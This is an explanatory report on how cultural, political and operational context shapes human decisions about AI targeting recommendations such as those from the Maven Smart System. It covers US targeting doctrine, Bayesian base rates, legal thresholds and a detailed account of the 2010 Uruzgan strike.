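# How cultural, political and operational context affects decisions on AI targeting recommendations

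## How an automated recommendation becomes a decision to attack

Armed forces increasingly use software to find and choose targets. An AI decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or actions to people, but does not itself release a weapon. Autonomous weapons, once someone activates them, select targets and apply force without further human intervention. A targeting recommendation from a decision-support system is a proposal to treat a person, object or place as a target, with or without a numerical score. A person then decides whether to strike, keep watching or refuse. That decision depends on context as well as on the recommendation, because context affects what the evidence means, what else the force could do and how much error it can accept.

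In a hypothetical case, a surveillance drone films a flatbed truck carrying long tubes beside a low building at the edge of a town. Object-detection software draws a box around the truck and labels it a rocket launcher, with a confidence score of 85 per cent.

### The targeting cycle

In the United States armed forces, an automated recommendation enters the joint targeting cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the cycle into six phases, which staffs repeat and often run in parallel. Commanders follow this doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require a different approach.

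The cycle starts when the commander states the operation's objectives, which targets have priority, what criteria identify them and who may validate them. A rocket launcher matters more to a commander who must stop rocket fire on a port than to one who must keep a road open for aid convoys. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* states as a basic tenet that a target is important only because of what it enables the adversary to do.

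The next step is target development, in which analysts work out what the truck is, what it does for the enemy and how it fits with other things the enemy depends on. A camera captures physical characteristics such as shape, size and heat, but the U.S. Air Force acknowledges that analysts usually cannot observe a target's function directly and may have to speculate. They may not be able to tell, for example, whether the truck fires rockets, transports them or carries drainpipes. Where the risk of a mistake is high, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target. Vetting is optional because the agencies could not vet every target, and the commander keeps the authority to strike even if they express doubts. The candidate target then goes to validation, a check against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the force's own orders.

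In the third phase, capabilities analysis, specialists match weapons to the truck's vulnerabilities and estimate the effects, including harm to people nearby. They also assess feasibility, and rule out an otherwise suitable missile if the truck is across a border where the force has no authority to use lethal weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution planners against reusing such estimates in different circumstances, because fairly small differences can change the result.

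The commander then approves, rejects or amends the list of proposed targets, and planners assign forces to those that remain. Intelligence officers can raise concerns at this point, for example that a truck may lead analysts to a depot if it is followed rather than struck. During the fifth phase, mission planning and execution, the attacking unit works out the details while staff confirm that the truck is still in the expected place and worth hitting. Combat assessment comes last and covers the damage to the target, how the weapon performed, any harm to other people or property, and whether to attack again.

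How fully staffs carry out this process depends on the time available. In deliberate targeting, they know of a target early enough to plan an attack on it, either for a set time or on call. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. The truck is a dynamic target. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating the two categories with fixed and mobile targets, since planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets.

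Dynamic targeting has six quick steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the "find" step, Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine allows for five ways of handling a new detection. Staff may recognise it as a target they have already planned for, or treat it as a potential target that needs fast action. They may also pass it to the slower deliberate process, keep watching because they cannot yet tell what it is, or rule it out by discarding it or adding it to the list of protected objects. The last three involve no immediate strike. Under this doctrine, the general standards of diligence are the same as in deliberate targeting, but staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they attack it.

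### Identification, permission and expected harm

Before an attack, staff must establish positive identification, the required degree of certainty that a proposed target is a lawful military target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define it by the kinds of observation that support it, such as visual recognition, electronic signals and friend-or-foe systems. Their definition gives no percentage, so staff cannot tell from a score of 85 per cent alone whether the truck qualifies. Allies have also differed on when the check takes place. In NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, Italy recorded its position that forces acquire positive identification during the execution phase only when the targeting is dynamic.

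Rules of engagement are a state's orders on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. They can forbid attacks that the law allows. A government might permit attacks on rocket launchers only outside towns, or only while a crew is preparing to fire. Either order would rule out a strike on the truck for now.

Before a strike, staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects. American staffs use a standard method, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that a decision to strike or to refer the case upwards may not rest on the numbers alone. If the expected harm exceeds the criteria for the theatre of war, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. They also review targets if striking them could cause serious diplomatic, environmental or public-relations damage.

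The no-strike list covers protected places, such as schools, hospitals, religious sites and certain embassies. NATO may list a place for reasons of policy, and attacking it would then breach policy but not necessarily the law. Germany entered a reservation to the NATO doctrine for this reason. American forces keep a separate list of restricted targets, which are valid targets with conditions attached, such as a ban on cluster munitions or a duty to consult another agency first.

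### What Maven receives, computes and displays

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to apply computer vision to a large backlog of drone video. American drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of footage by 2019, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024). Google was an early partner but left after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The programme's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, a software platform for intelligence and targeting.

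More than 100,000 personnel now use Maven, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The platform has reportedly replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October 2026 the Marine Corps announced access for all its commands. Defense officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

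The clearest public account of how Maven works is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Maven takes in many data feeds, including satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Maven combines these feeds on one map, so an analyst can move from a radar track to a video image of the same spot without changing systems.

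Computer-vision models trained on images that people have labelled then search the imagery. A model labels the truck "rocket launcher" because the truck's features resemble those of launchers in the training data. A yellow box appears around it on the user's screen, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label.

The next step is pairing a weapon with the target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected object and sees which aircraft or other weapons are nearby. A recommendation algorithm ranks these options, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same interface.

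Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, add a further layer that lets analysts ask questions in ordinary language, search for patterns across thousands of detections and request possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude initially filled this role. The company then had a contract dispute with the Pentagon, and Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reported that OpenAI had replaced Anthropic.

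Nadibaidze and colleagues group decision-support systems by whether they describe a situation, predict what may happen or prescribe an action, and note that many do several of these at once. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a publication on military decision-making from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), compares two outputs about a vehicle. The descriptive output identifies it as an armoured fighting vehicle. The predictive and prescriptive output identifies it as an enemy tank with 85 per cent confidence, adds that it poses a threat and recommends long-range artillery. The second output contains several more judgements, and a user who accepts it accepts all of them together.

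The main attraction of AI targeting tools is speed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines the exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Because the comparison is of efficiency in exercises, it is weak evidence of how often the smaller team would misjudge a target in combat. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds, or 72 seconds per decision for each person if 20 people shared the work evenly.

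### What the output usually leaves out

A box, a label and a ranked list of weapons omit much of what the commander has to judge. The score measures how closely the truck resembles training images, not the probability that it is a lawful target, which also depends on how common launchers are in that area. The label does not establish who owns the truck, who is in it, whether the tubes have an innocent explanation, when anyone last checked how the building beside it is used, or what the force would lose by waiting an hour.

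Some of this information may be available elsewhere in the platform. CSIS reports that Maven also shows the location of civilian populations in its interface, and public demonstrations show only part of a system that operates largely on classified networks. But users have to know that information is missing before they look for it. The local meaning of a truck full of pipes is also harder to rank than time, distance or fuel.

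Recommendations also often omit the conditions in which a model works well. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it, but this was during an exercise, when they had the time and contacts to do so. The ICRC argues that as machine-learning systems grow more complex, their assumptions become harder to show to users. It also warns that when one system merges many analytical steps into a single output, the human role may shrink to approving or rejecting a finished plan.

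CSIS is more optimistic, concluding that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because people validate the labels. It cites no test of that claim, and confirming that a box contains a truck with tubes is a much narrower task than judging whether to attack the truck. After the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, Defense One (2026) argued instead that Maven moves proposals along faster than people can validate them. This was the outlet's own inference from a case of outdated target data, and it does not establish that the software caused the error.

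### The legal rules

International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, places its duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. The ICRC accepts that these people may use software to inform their judgement, but it considers a single system's output unlikely to be enough on its own, because commanders must assess the information available from all sources.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, attackers must presume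 that they are. A similar presumption covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, though it accepts many of the same rules as customary law. If attackers cannot tell whether the truck is carrying rockets or drainpipes, the presumption counts against an attack.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Attackers must not proceed if they expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The law provides no formula for weighing the two. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a crowded port offers a larger advantage than destroying one with no ammunition, so a commander may lawfully risk more civilian harm in the first case.

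Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimize civilian harm. They have to verify the target, choose weapons and timing with civilians in mind, and give warning where circumstances permit. In an account reproduced by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Army officers describe an operation in Afghanistan's Sami Ghar mountains in September 2003. Before the attack, American teams broadcast radio messages and distributed posters to keep civilians away. On the night of the attack, staff assessed the risk of collateral damage before an AC-130 gunship fired, and the officers reported eight enemy dead. Such preparation takes time. If the target is a truck that may drive off in ten minutes, attackers can take fewer precautions, but they can usually still take some.

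All three rules depend on the circumstances at the time. The Protocol's definition of a military objective includes the phrase "in the circumstances ruling at the time", and the Joint Chiefs of Staff use the same words to define collateral damage. The lawfulness of a decision depends on what the commander knew, or could reasonably have found out, when making it, not on later discoveries. Ignorance is a poor defence if a feasible check would have revealed the mistake. The truck may be a military objective at noon, when it is loaded with rockets and has a crew around it. If the crew has returned it to a farmer by evening, it may no longer be one, but the software might still give it the same label.

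### Three kinds of context

Three kinds of context affect how a recommendation should be interpreted. Cultural context consists of the local customs and ways of life that determine what observed behaviour means. If farmers in the district move irrigation pipes on flatbed trucks every spring, tubes on a truck are weak evidence of a rocket launcher. They would be stronger evidence in a district where nobody irrigates.

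Operational context is the military situation at the time of the decision: the location, the urgency, the age of the information, and the available weapons and alternatives. A commander with a second drone overhead can wait for a better view, but one whose troops are about to come under fire may not be able to wait. If the latest image of the recommended target is six hours old, the commander does not know what is there now.

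Political context means the government aims, rules, alliances and likely public consequences that determine which strikes are allowed and who may approve them. For example, the truck might be near the border of a neutral state, or the aircraft that would strike it might belong to an ally with stricter rules.

The groups overlap in practice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of an enemy's weapons of mass destruction. In a major war, a commander may accept a higher risk to civilians and friendly forces to strike them quickly. In a limited operation, the risk of collateral damage may call for slower and more detailed coordination before striking the same target. Both the political stakes and the military urgency differ between the two cases.

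American doctrine thus already provides for different decisions about the same target, but that does not make every difference justified. Two officers with the same information may disagree about the truck because one knows the district, or because one is tired and trusts the software too much. The problem is to distinguish cases in which the same output should lead to different decisions from those in which somebody has made a mistake.

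## Why the same recommendation can justify different decisions

Two officers who receive the same recommendation can reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake. A flagged person may be much more likely to be a fighter in one officer's district than in the other's. The officers may also face different consequences if they strike a civilian or let a fighter go. Probability theory deals with the first difference, and decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, deals with the second.

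### From a flag to a probability

Suppose software searches drone video for people carrying rifles and flags them as suspected fighters. It flags 90 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of civilians. In a district of 10,000 people where 1 per cent are fighters, it flags 90 of the 100 fighters and 495 of the 9,900 civilians, so only 15 per cent of the flagged people are fighters. In a district of the same size where 30 per cent are fighters, it flags 2,700 fighters and 350 civilians, so 89 per cent of the flagged people are fighters, even though the reviewer could see an identical image in both districts.

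The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is easiest to use with odds, meaning the number of fighters for each civilian:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, which is the share of people in the district who are lawful targets. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the sign appears among lawful targets than among civilians, which here is 90 divided by 5, or 18. In the first district the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of 18 to 99, or a 15 per cent probability that a person showing the sign is a lawful target. In the second district the prior odds are 30 to 70, which become 540 to 70, or 89 per cent.

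*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls the problem in the first district a base-rate trap. When targets are rare, false alarms can greatly outnumber correct flags, which makes a flag almost worthless. For this detector, most flags are wrong wherever fighters make up less than about 5 per cent of the population. A stricter setting helps only partly. If operators adjust the software to flag 60 per cent of fighters and 1 per cent of civilians, a fighter is 60 times as likely to be flagged as a civilian, but still only 38 per cent of the people flagged in the first district are fighters, and the software now misses 40 of the 100 fighters there.

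People tend to overlook the base rate in this calculation. Researchers have measured the error among medical students and staff, and *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) examines it among students learning to build classifiers. One known remedy is to count people, as in the example above, instead of combining percentages.

Local custom changes the likelihood ratio. Suppose that herders in the second district carry rifles to protect their animals, so the software flags 30 per cent of civilians instead of 5, and the ratio falls from 18 to 3. The software now flags 2,100 civilians along with the 2,700 fighters, and the probability that a flagged person is a fighter drops from 89 per cent to 56. The software has recognised the rifles correctly, but a rifle is much weaker evidence that someone is a fighter.

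Fighters can also weaken the sign. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) mentions hiding weapons, going without a uniform and travelling with a child as ways to pass for a civilian. If fighters in the second district learn to hide their rifles and the software flags only 30 per cent of them, a flagged person has a 72 per cent chance of being a fighter, even without the herders' custom. A ratio that developers measured last year may therefore be wrong today.

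The probability that a flagged person is a lawful target also depends on the legal definition used. The military lawyers Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the law of targeting*, hold that an attacker may target any member of an organised armed group, and many states agree. The ICRC limits this to members with a continuous combat function. On the broader view, all 2,700 fighters among the 3,050 flagged people are lawful targets, or 89 per cent. If a third of those fighters are cooks and clerks, only 1,800 are lawful targets on the ICRC's view, or 59 per cent. Two allies with the same software and intelligence could therefore disagree about the probability.

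### From a probability to a decision

A probability alone does not tell a commander whether to strike. Let *p* be the probability that the flagged person is a fighter, *B* the value of striking a real target and *C* the cost of striking a civilian. *B* includes any harm the fighter would otherwise have done. The expected benefit of a strike is *pB* and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. The benefit exceeds the cost only if

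*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. A strike is acceptable when the probability of being right exceeds it. If *C* equals *B*, the threshold is 50 per cent. If striking a civilian is nine times as bad as striking a fighter is good, it is 90 per cent. A flag with an 89 per cent probability of being right meets the first threshold but not the second. The table applies both thresholds to the example, including a case in which the force waits for a second sign.

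| Setting | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Probability of a fighter | Threshold 50% (*C*/*B* = 1) | Threshold 90% (*C*/*B* = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% are fighters | 90 | 495 | 15% | Fails | Fails |
| 30% are fighters | 2,700 | 350 | 89% | Passes | Fails |
| 30% are fighters, and many civilians carry rifles | 2,700 | 2,100 | 56% | Passes | Fails |
| 30% are fighters, and a second sign appears | 2,025 | 53 | 97% | Passes | Passes |

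The threshold is a special case of a longer formula that Schmitt and Schauss propose. They multiply the value of the commander's desired effect by the probability of achieving it, and compare this with the value of the unintended harm multiplied by its probability. Achieving the effect requires a correct identification, a strike that hits its target and a real link between the damage and the wider aim. If the strike is equally likely to kill the person whether they are a fighter or a civilian, that probability cancels out and leaves the simple threshold, with the link to the wider aim included in *B*.

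The longer formula includes details that the short one leaves out. If an armed group can replace a dead leader within days, killing him achieves less. Halving *B* for this reason would raise *C*/*B* from 4.5 to 9 and the threshold from 82 per cent to 90. A bomb may also be more likely to destroy an ordinary house than the hardened bunker that analysts mistook it for. If the bomb would certainly destroy a house but has only a 60 per cent chance of destroying a bunker, and *B* equals *C*, the threshold rises from 50 per cent to 62.5.

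Neither version covers bystanders. Even if the identification is certain, the commander has to consider proportionality, which Schmitt and Schauss treat in a separate calculation.

### The value of waiting

A commander can often keep watching before deciding. Suppose that within an hour 75 per cent of fighters, but only 15 per cent of civilians, visit a building where the armed group stores weapons, which gives this second sign a likelihood ratio of 5. If the flagged person in the second district goes there, the probability that they are a fighter rises from 89 per cent to 97 per cent. If they don't go within the hour, it falls to 69 per cent.

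In the model, waiting is useful only if the result could change the decision. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the commander would strike whether or not the second sign appears, because the estimate would be 97 per cent with it and 69 per cent without it. At a threshold of 90 per cent, the commander is not permitted to strike now but would be if the second sign appears.

At an intermediate *C*/*B* of 4, the threshold is 80 per cent. An immediate strike meets it, but waiting can still be better. If each fighter struck counts as plus 1 and each civilian struck as minus 4, striking all 3,050 flagged people scores 1,300. Waiting, and striking only those who show the second sign, scores about 1,815, because it spares nearly 300 civilians, though it also misses 675 fighters. Waiting is worse if more than about 28 per cent of the flagged people move out of reach in the meantime.

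The law can require another check even when it has no value in the model. Schmitt and Schauss argue that an attacker who has already reached the necessary certainty must still use any feasible means to resolve the remaining doubt. This duty applies whenever there is more than speculation that the target is civilian. Whether a check is feasible depends on factors such as the time available, the risk to the attacker's own forces and the chance of losing the target. They would excuse an attacker from a check only if its military disadvantage were excessive compared with the civilian harm at stake, and they reject the claim that any added risk to troops is enough.

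### Counting the same fact twice

The probability rises from 89 to 97 per cent only if the second sign is independent of the first. This means that fighters who carry rifles must be no more likely than other fighters to visit the store, and the same must hold among civilians. If the second sign is another analyst's report on the same video, the probability stays at 89 per cent.

Reviewers can also count a district's base rate twice. Suppose the software has already used the second district's base rate and displays a probability of 89 per cent. A reviewer knows that 30 per cent of people there are fighters, against 5 per cent nationally, and raises the figure because the area is dangerous. The local prior odds are about 8.1 times the national ones. Multiplying the displayed odds of 7.7 to 1 by 8.1 gives about 63 to 1, or 98 per cent. The real probability is still 89 per cent, but the reviewer's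 incorrect figure is above the 90 per cent threshold.

If the software had used the national base rate, it would display 49 per cent, and the same adjustment would correctly raise this to 89. A reviewer therefore needs to know which base rate the software used before adjusting for the area.

Double counting can also make a reviewer too sceptical. If the software already accounts for the herders' custom of carrying rifles, it displays a 56 per cent probability that the person is a fighter. A reviewer who then discounts the flag for the same custom arrives at 18 per cent and dismisses a person who is more likely than not a fighter.

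### When the score is not a probability

All these calculations assume that the displayed score is calibrated, meaning that about 89 per cent of the cases scored at 89 per cent turn out to be real targets. A classifier's scores are not automatically calibrated, so developers have to compare them with outcomes and correct them. A correction that works in one place can fail in another. If developers calibrate the rifle detector in the second district and then use it unchanged in the first, it will display 89 per cent for people who have a 15 per cent chance of being fighters.

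Outcomes are also hard to establish in war. Just Security recounts an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal of more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017. They found that one in five strikes killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some of the dead were near a genuine target, so the figure does not measure how often the coalition misidentified targets. But developers who calibrated a system against the coalition's records would have used data that omitted most of the civilian deaths.

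Human probability estimates are not safe to rely on. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found that the intuitions of about 2,000 national security officials were "overwhelmingly overconfident". This is only indirect evidence about target review, but the possible effect is large. If a reviewer judges people 90 per cent likely to be fighters but only 70 per cent of them are, the odds that any one of them is a fighter are about 2.3 to 1 rather than 9 to 1.

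### Rules that a high value cannot outweigh

The formula treats every consideration as a cost or a benefit, but some legal rules forbid an attack whatever the benefit. The law forbids attacking a fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, even though that person is certainly a fighter, so *p* is 100 per cent and passes any threshold. Giving *C* a very large value would not capture the rule, because a large enough *B* could still outweigh it. Commanders can use the formula only for strikes that no such rule forbids.

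A harder problem arises when *B* is very large. Suppose that any fighter in the first district might be about to carry out a mass killing, and that a commander values stopping a fighter at nine times the harm of striking a civilian. The threshold falls to 10 per cent. A person flagged there has a 15 per cent chance of being a fighter, which is above the threshold, even though 495 of the 585 people flagged are civilians.

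The legal scholar Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, rejects pure balancing because it would permit soldiers to intentionally kill people who are probably, or almost certainly, civilians. Haque argues that killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop someone else from killing, and that soldiers must therefore reasonably believe that a person is a combatant before they weigh anything else. This requirement sets a fixed minimum for the model's threshold. Above that minimum, soldiers need less certainty as the danger increases. A soldier who sees three armed men needs the most certainty if the men pose no immediate threat, less if they are about to attack a similar number of people, and only the minimum if they are about to attack many more.

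Philosophers and lawyers disagree about the minimum probability required for an attack. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) sets it at the preponderance of the evidence, or more likely than not. It also argues that Haque double-counts the difference between killing and letting die by applying it again above that minimum. *In Dubious Battle* rejects thresholds as the basis for an ethics of killing and prefers a general theory of choice under uncertainty. Such a theory can treat mistaken killings as very bad, but as long as it gives them finite weight, a sufficiently valuable target will reduce the required probability to almost zero.

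Schmitt and Schauss argue that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, provided that the identification rests on more than speculation. They defend this balancing as closer to existing law than Haque's moral theory. They point to ICRC guidance under which the acceptable doubt depends on the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm that an error would cause. The British military manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". The states that negotiated Additional Protocol I never agreed how much doubt should prevent an attack. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* welcomes the Pentagon's decision to rely on commanders' good-faith assessments.

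These sources show that the required certainty varies, but not that it can fall to 15 per cent. The Protocol's presumption of civilian status would seem to mean little if soldiers could attack someone who is probably a civilian. Haque is more convincing on this point, and a floor of at least 50 per cent fits the presumption better than the formula alone.

The law professor Geoffrey Corn has suggested a compromise with several fixed levels of certainty, borrowed from American rules on police searches. As Schmitt and Schauss describe it, reasonable suspicion would be enough to attack ordinary enemy troops and equipment. Attackers would need probable cause for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, a preponderance of the evidence for civilians taking part in the fighting, and something like clear and convincing proof for unconventional targets far from any battlefield. Soldiers could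 learn these levels more easily than a formula, but two very different cases might fall under the same level.

### Lives and military advantage have no common scale

To calculate *C*/*B*, someone has to express a civilian's life and a military advantage in the same units, and no agreed units exist. Delegates raised this objection in the 1970s when they negotiated the rule of proportionality, which requires a similar comparison. Schmitt and Schauss accept that nobody can express the value of an attack mathematically. They offer their formulas as a way to think about a decision and warn against applying them mechanically.

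A commander who cannot put a number on *B* or *C* can still work out how large *C* would have to be, relative to *B*, to rule out a strike. If a flag means an 89 per cent chance that the person is a fighter, a strike is justified only if *C* is less than 7.7 times *B*. At 56 per cent, the limit is about 1.3. A commander who is sure that striking a civilian would be much worse than letting this particular fighter escape can therefore reject the second flag. The first flag is a closer case, and two conscientious commanders could disagree about it.

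The model is therefore better at showing why two decisions differ than at proving that either is correct. If one officer rejects the recommendation because herders in the district carry rifles, the disagreement is about *p*, and evidence about local habits could settle it. If the officers differ only because the other considers the target more important, more video will not settle the disagreement.

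### Prediction and judgement

The distinction between *p* and the values *B* and *C* matches one that the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay draw between prediction and judgement in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). For them, prediction means filling in missing information from the available data, and judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* gives an everyday example. Software can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

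Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make human judgement more valuable. As AI makes prediction easier, armed forces will make more predictions, and someone has to decide whether to act on each one. A force's most important judgements are about its objectives and rules of engagement. These depend on political preferences and moral values, and Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI can contribute little to them.

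Commanders can sometimes make the judgement in advance. An order to strike anyone flagged above 90 per cent outside towns applies the same *C*/*B* ratio to every case. This works if the cases are similar. If a ceasefire is due to begin in an hour, a ratio headquarters chose last month may no longer be appropriate. Goldfarb and Lindsay call situations with clear goals but sparse data an "automation risk" and use targeting error as their example. They also expect adversaries to change their behaviour once AI becomes good at predicting it.

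Prediction and judgement are harder to separate in practice. Whether cooks and clerks count as fighters is a legal judgement, and in the example it changed the prediction from 89 per cent to 59 per cent. When developers choose between flagging 5 per cent of civilians and flagging 1 per cent, they also decide how many missed fighters to accept. Other people have therefore made some of the judgements before a reviewer sees a flag. Goldfarb and Lindsay's case also rests on economic reasoning and the experience of businesses, not on tests with targeting staff. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2021) adds that war may not provide the good data and clear judgement on which commercial AI depends.

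### Targets that the law allows but a commander may spare

No one is obliged to attack a target, even if it is lawful and its identification is certain. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, the philosophers Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish between targets that a force can attack and targets that it should attack. They refer to the "naked soldier" cases that Michael Walzer discusses in his work on the ethics of war, in which an enemy soldier is bathing or sitting in the sun. The law generally allows an attack because he has not surrendered and is not wounded, but the person with the rifle may hesitate to shoot.

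Some reasons for sparing a lawful target fit easily into the formula. For example, killing a fighter might reveal the position of an observation post, which lowers the value of the strike. The reason for sparing the bathing soldier is harder to fit. He poses no threat while bathing, but he may be back at his gun in an hour, so the military value of killing him has hardly changed. The hesitation has more to do with seeing a man do something ordinary and harmless.

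Wood and Rebera take no position on whether killing him is permissible. They argue that a system can correctly identify him as a lawful target and still miss facts that matter to the decision. Developers cannot train a system on every such fact, they argue, but an experienced person may notice one without looking for it. Their argument is philosophical, and they offer no data on how often reviewers notice such facts, or whether they would notice them when the target appears as a box on a screen. A serious objection to the soldier's hesitation is that the man in the river may kill one of the soldier's comrades the next day. One commander might find this decisive and another might not, and the law would allow either decision.

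## Cultural context: what behaviour means in a particular place

Drone footage can show a man digging beside a road at two in the morning without showing whether he is burying a bomb or letting water into his field. A sharper image won't settle this, so the reviewer also has to know how people farm there. Digging at night, travelling in convoy or gathering in large numbers is weak evidence of hostility where civilians often do the same, as with carrying a rifle in the herders' district.

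Suppose a drone watches two farming valleys overnight, and in each valley four men are burying bombs by the road. Farmers in the first valley water their fields by day, so only one other person is digging at night, and four of the five diggers, or 80 per cent, are bomb-layers. In the second valley, farmers share a canal and take turns drawing water through the night. Sixty of them are out with spades, so only four of the 64 diggers, or about 6 per cent, are bomb-layers.

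The meaning of digging at night can also change within a single valley. If the canal opens in April, digging at night is strong evidence in March but weak evidence in May, when farmers may be irrigating. A reviewer who knows about the canal also knows to check whether the field is wet by morning, as it would be after irrigation.

### The Uruzgan strike

The most fully documented case of misread behaviour is an American airstrike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. No AI system was involved. People watched the video, interpreted it and decided to attack. Major General Timothy McHale investigated the strike for the US military and produced a file of about 2,000 pages. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) made public the official transcript of the drone crew's conversations, which the Los Angeles Times had obtained.

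At about 3 a.m., a US Special Forces team landed near the village of Khod with some 30 Afghan soldiers and police to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio messages called on fighters to gather for an attack. A few miles to the north, the crew of an AC-130 gunship saw vehicles heading towards the village. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) reports that the vehicles had no known connection with the messages apart from being in the area. The soldier who coordinated aircraft for the team nevertheless called them "bad" from the start. The gunship's crew could not confirm any weapons, and the aircraft soon ran low on fuel, so a Predator drone took over. The drone's crew was in Nevada, while image analysts known as screeners watched the same video in Florida.

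On the infrared camera, the passengers seemed to have a cold patch across their chests. The drone's pilot suggested that they were hiding weapons under their traditional clothes. At 6.17 a.m. the vehicles stopped and people got out for the dawn prayer. Devout Muslims perform this prayer every day, but the crew took it as confirmation that the passengers were Taliban.

The troops at Khod also found the journey itself suspicious. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, from Geographical Imaginations, quotes extensively from McHale's file. In it, the team's second-in-command recalls the Afghan forces beside him saying that nobody came down from there at night with lights on, and that they had seen Taliban reinforcements arrive this way before. The air coordinator believed that anyone who owned a vehicle in such a poor area was either Taliban or supported by them.

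The passengers were in fact Hazaras, members of an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted. Their route to Kandahar crossed Taliban territory, so they travelled together in the dark for safety.

The screeners reported at least one child at 5.36 a.m. and two children shortly afterwards. The drone's sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot told the troops that there were two "possible" children. Two hours later, he reported 21 military-aged males, no females and two possible children. The air coordinator asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. Without consulting the screeners, the crew suggested they were about 12. The screeners then accepted the word "adolescents" and reduced the number to one. The coordinator replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

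By then the vehicles had turned west, away from Khod. The crew and the troops suspected that the vehicles were circling round to attack from another direction. The lead screener told the crew that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far away to be outflanking anyone. The crew did not pass her assessment to the troops.

Brad Cowan, a military lawyer at the special operations headquarters in Kandahar, advised that there were insufficient grounds for an airstrike. The vehicles were almost 13 kilometres from the troops and moving away, and there were probably children on board. He later told the investigators that a few AK-47 rifles did not show hostile intent, because "Everybody has a weapon in this country." The headquarters decided to send helicopters to stop the vehicles so that troops could search them and question the occupants. The ground commander knew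 nothing of this plan. He believed that the vehicles were about to finish encircling his force, and at 8.46 a.m. two helicopters under his authority destroyed all three.

The survivors did not try to flee. Observers saw women in the wreckage within six minutes and children within 25. Nobody found any weapons. Village elders identified 23 dead, while the military investigators counted 15 or 16. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's official announcement, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), reported up to 23 killed and 12 injured.

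McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, but he found that the strike went against the intention of a 2009 directive on reducing civilian deaths. He criticised training, communication and decision-making, and concluded that the drone crew had failed to pass on assessments that could have prevented the strike. Several officers received letters of reprimand, which usually end an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

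Holder criticises the inquiry as well as the crew. In his reading of the transcript, the crew treated the rules as a checklist: find weapons, establish that the passengers were adult men and describe their driving as tactical. Nobody on the recording asks who else the passengers might be, and the investigators did not treat that as a failing. Holder acknowledges that one case cannot show how common this is. The transcript supports his description of this crew, but it omits conversations held elsewhere, including Cowan's advice.

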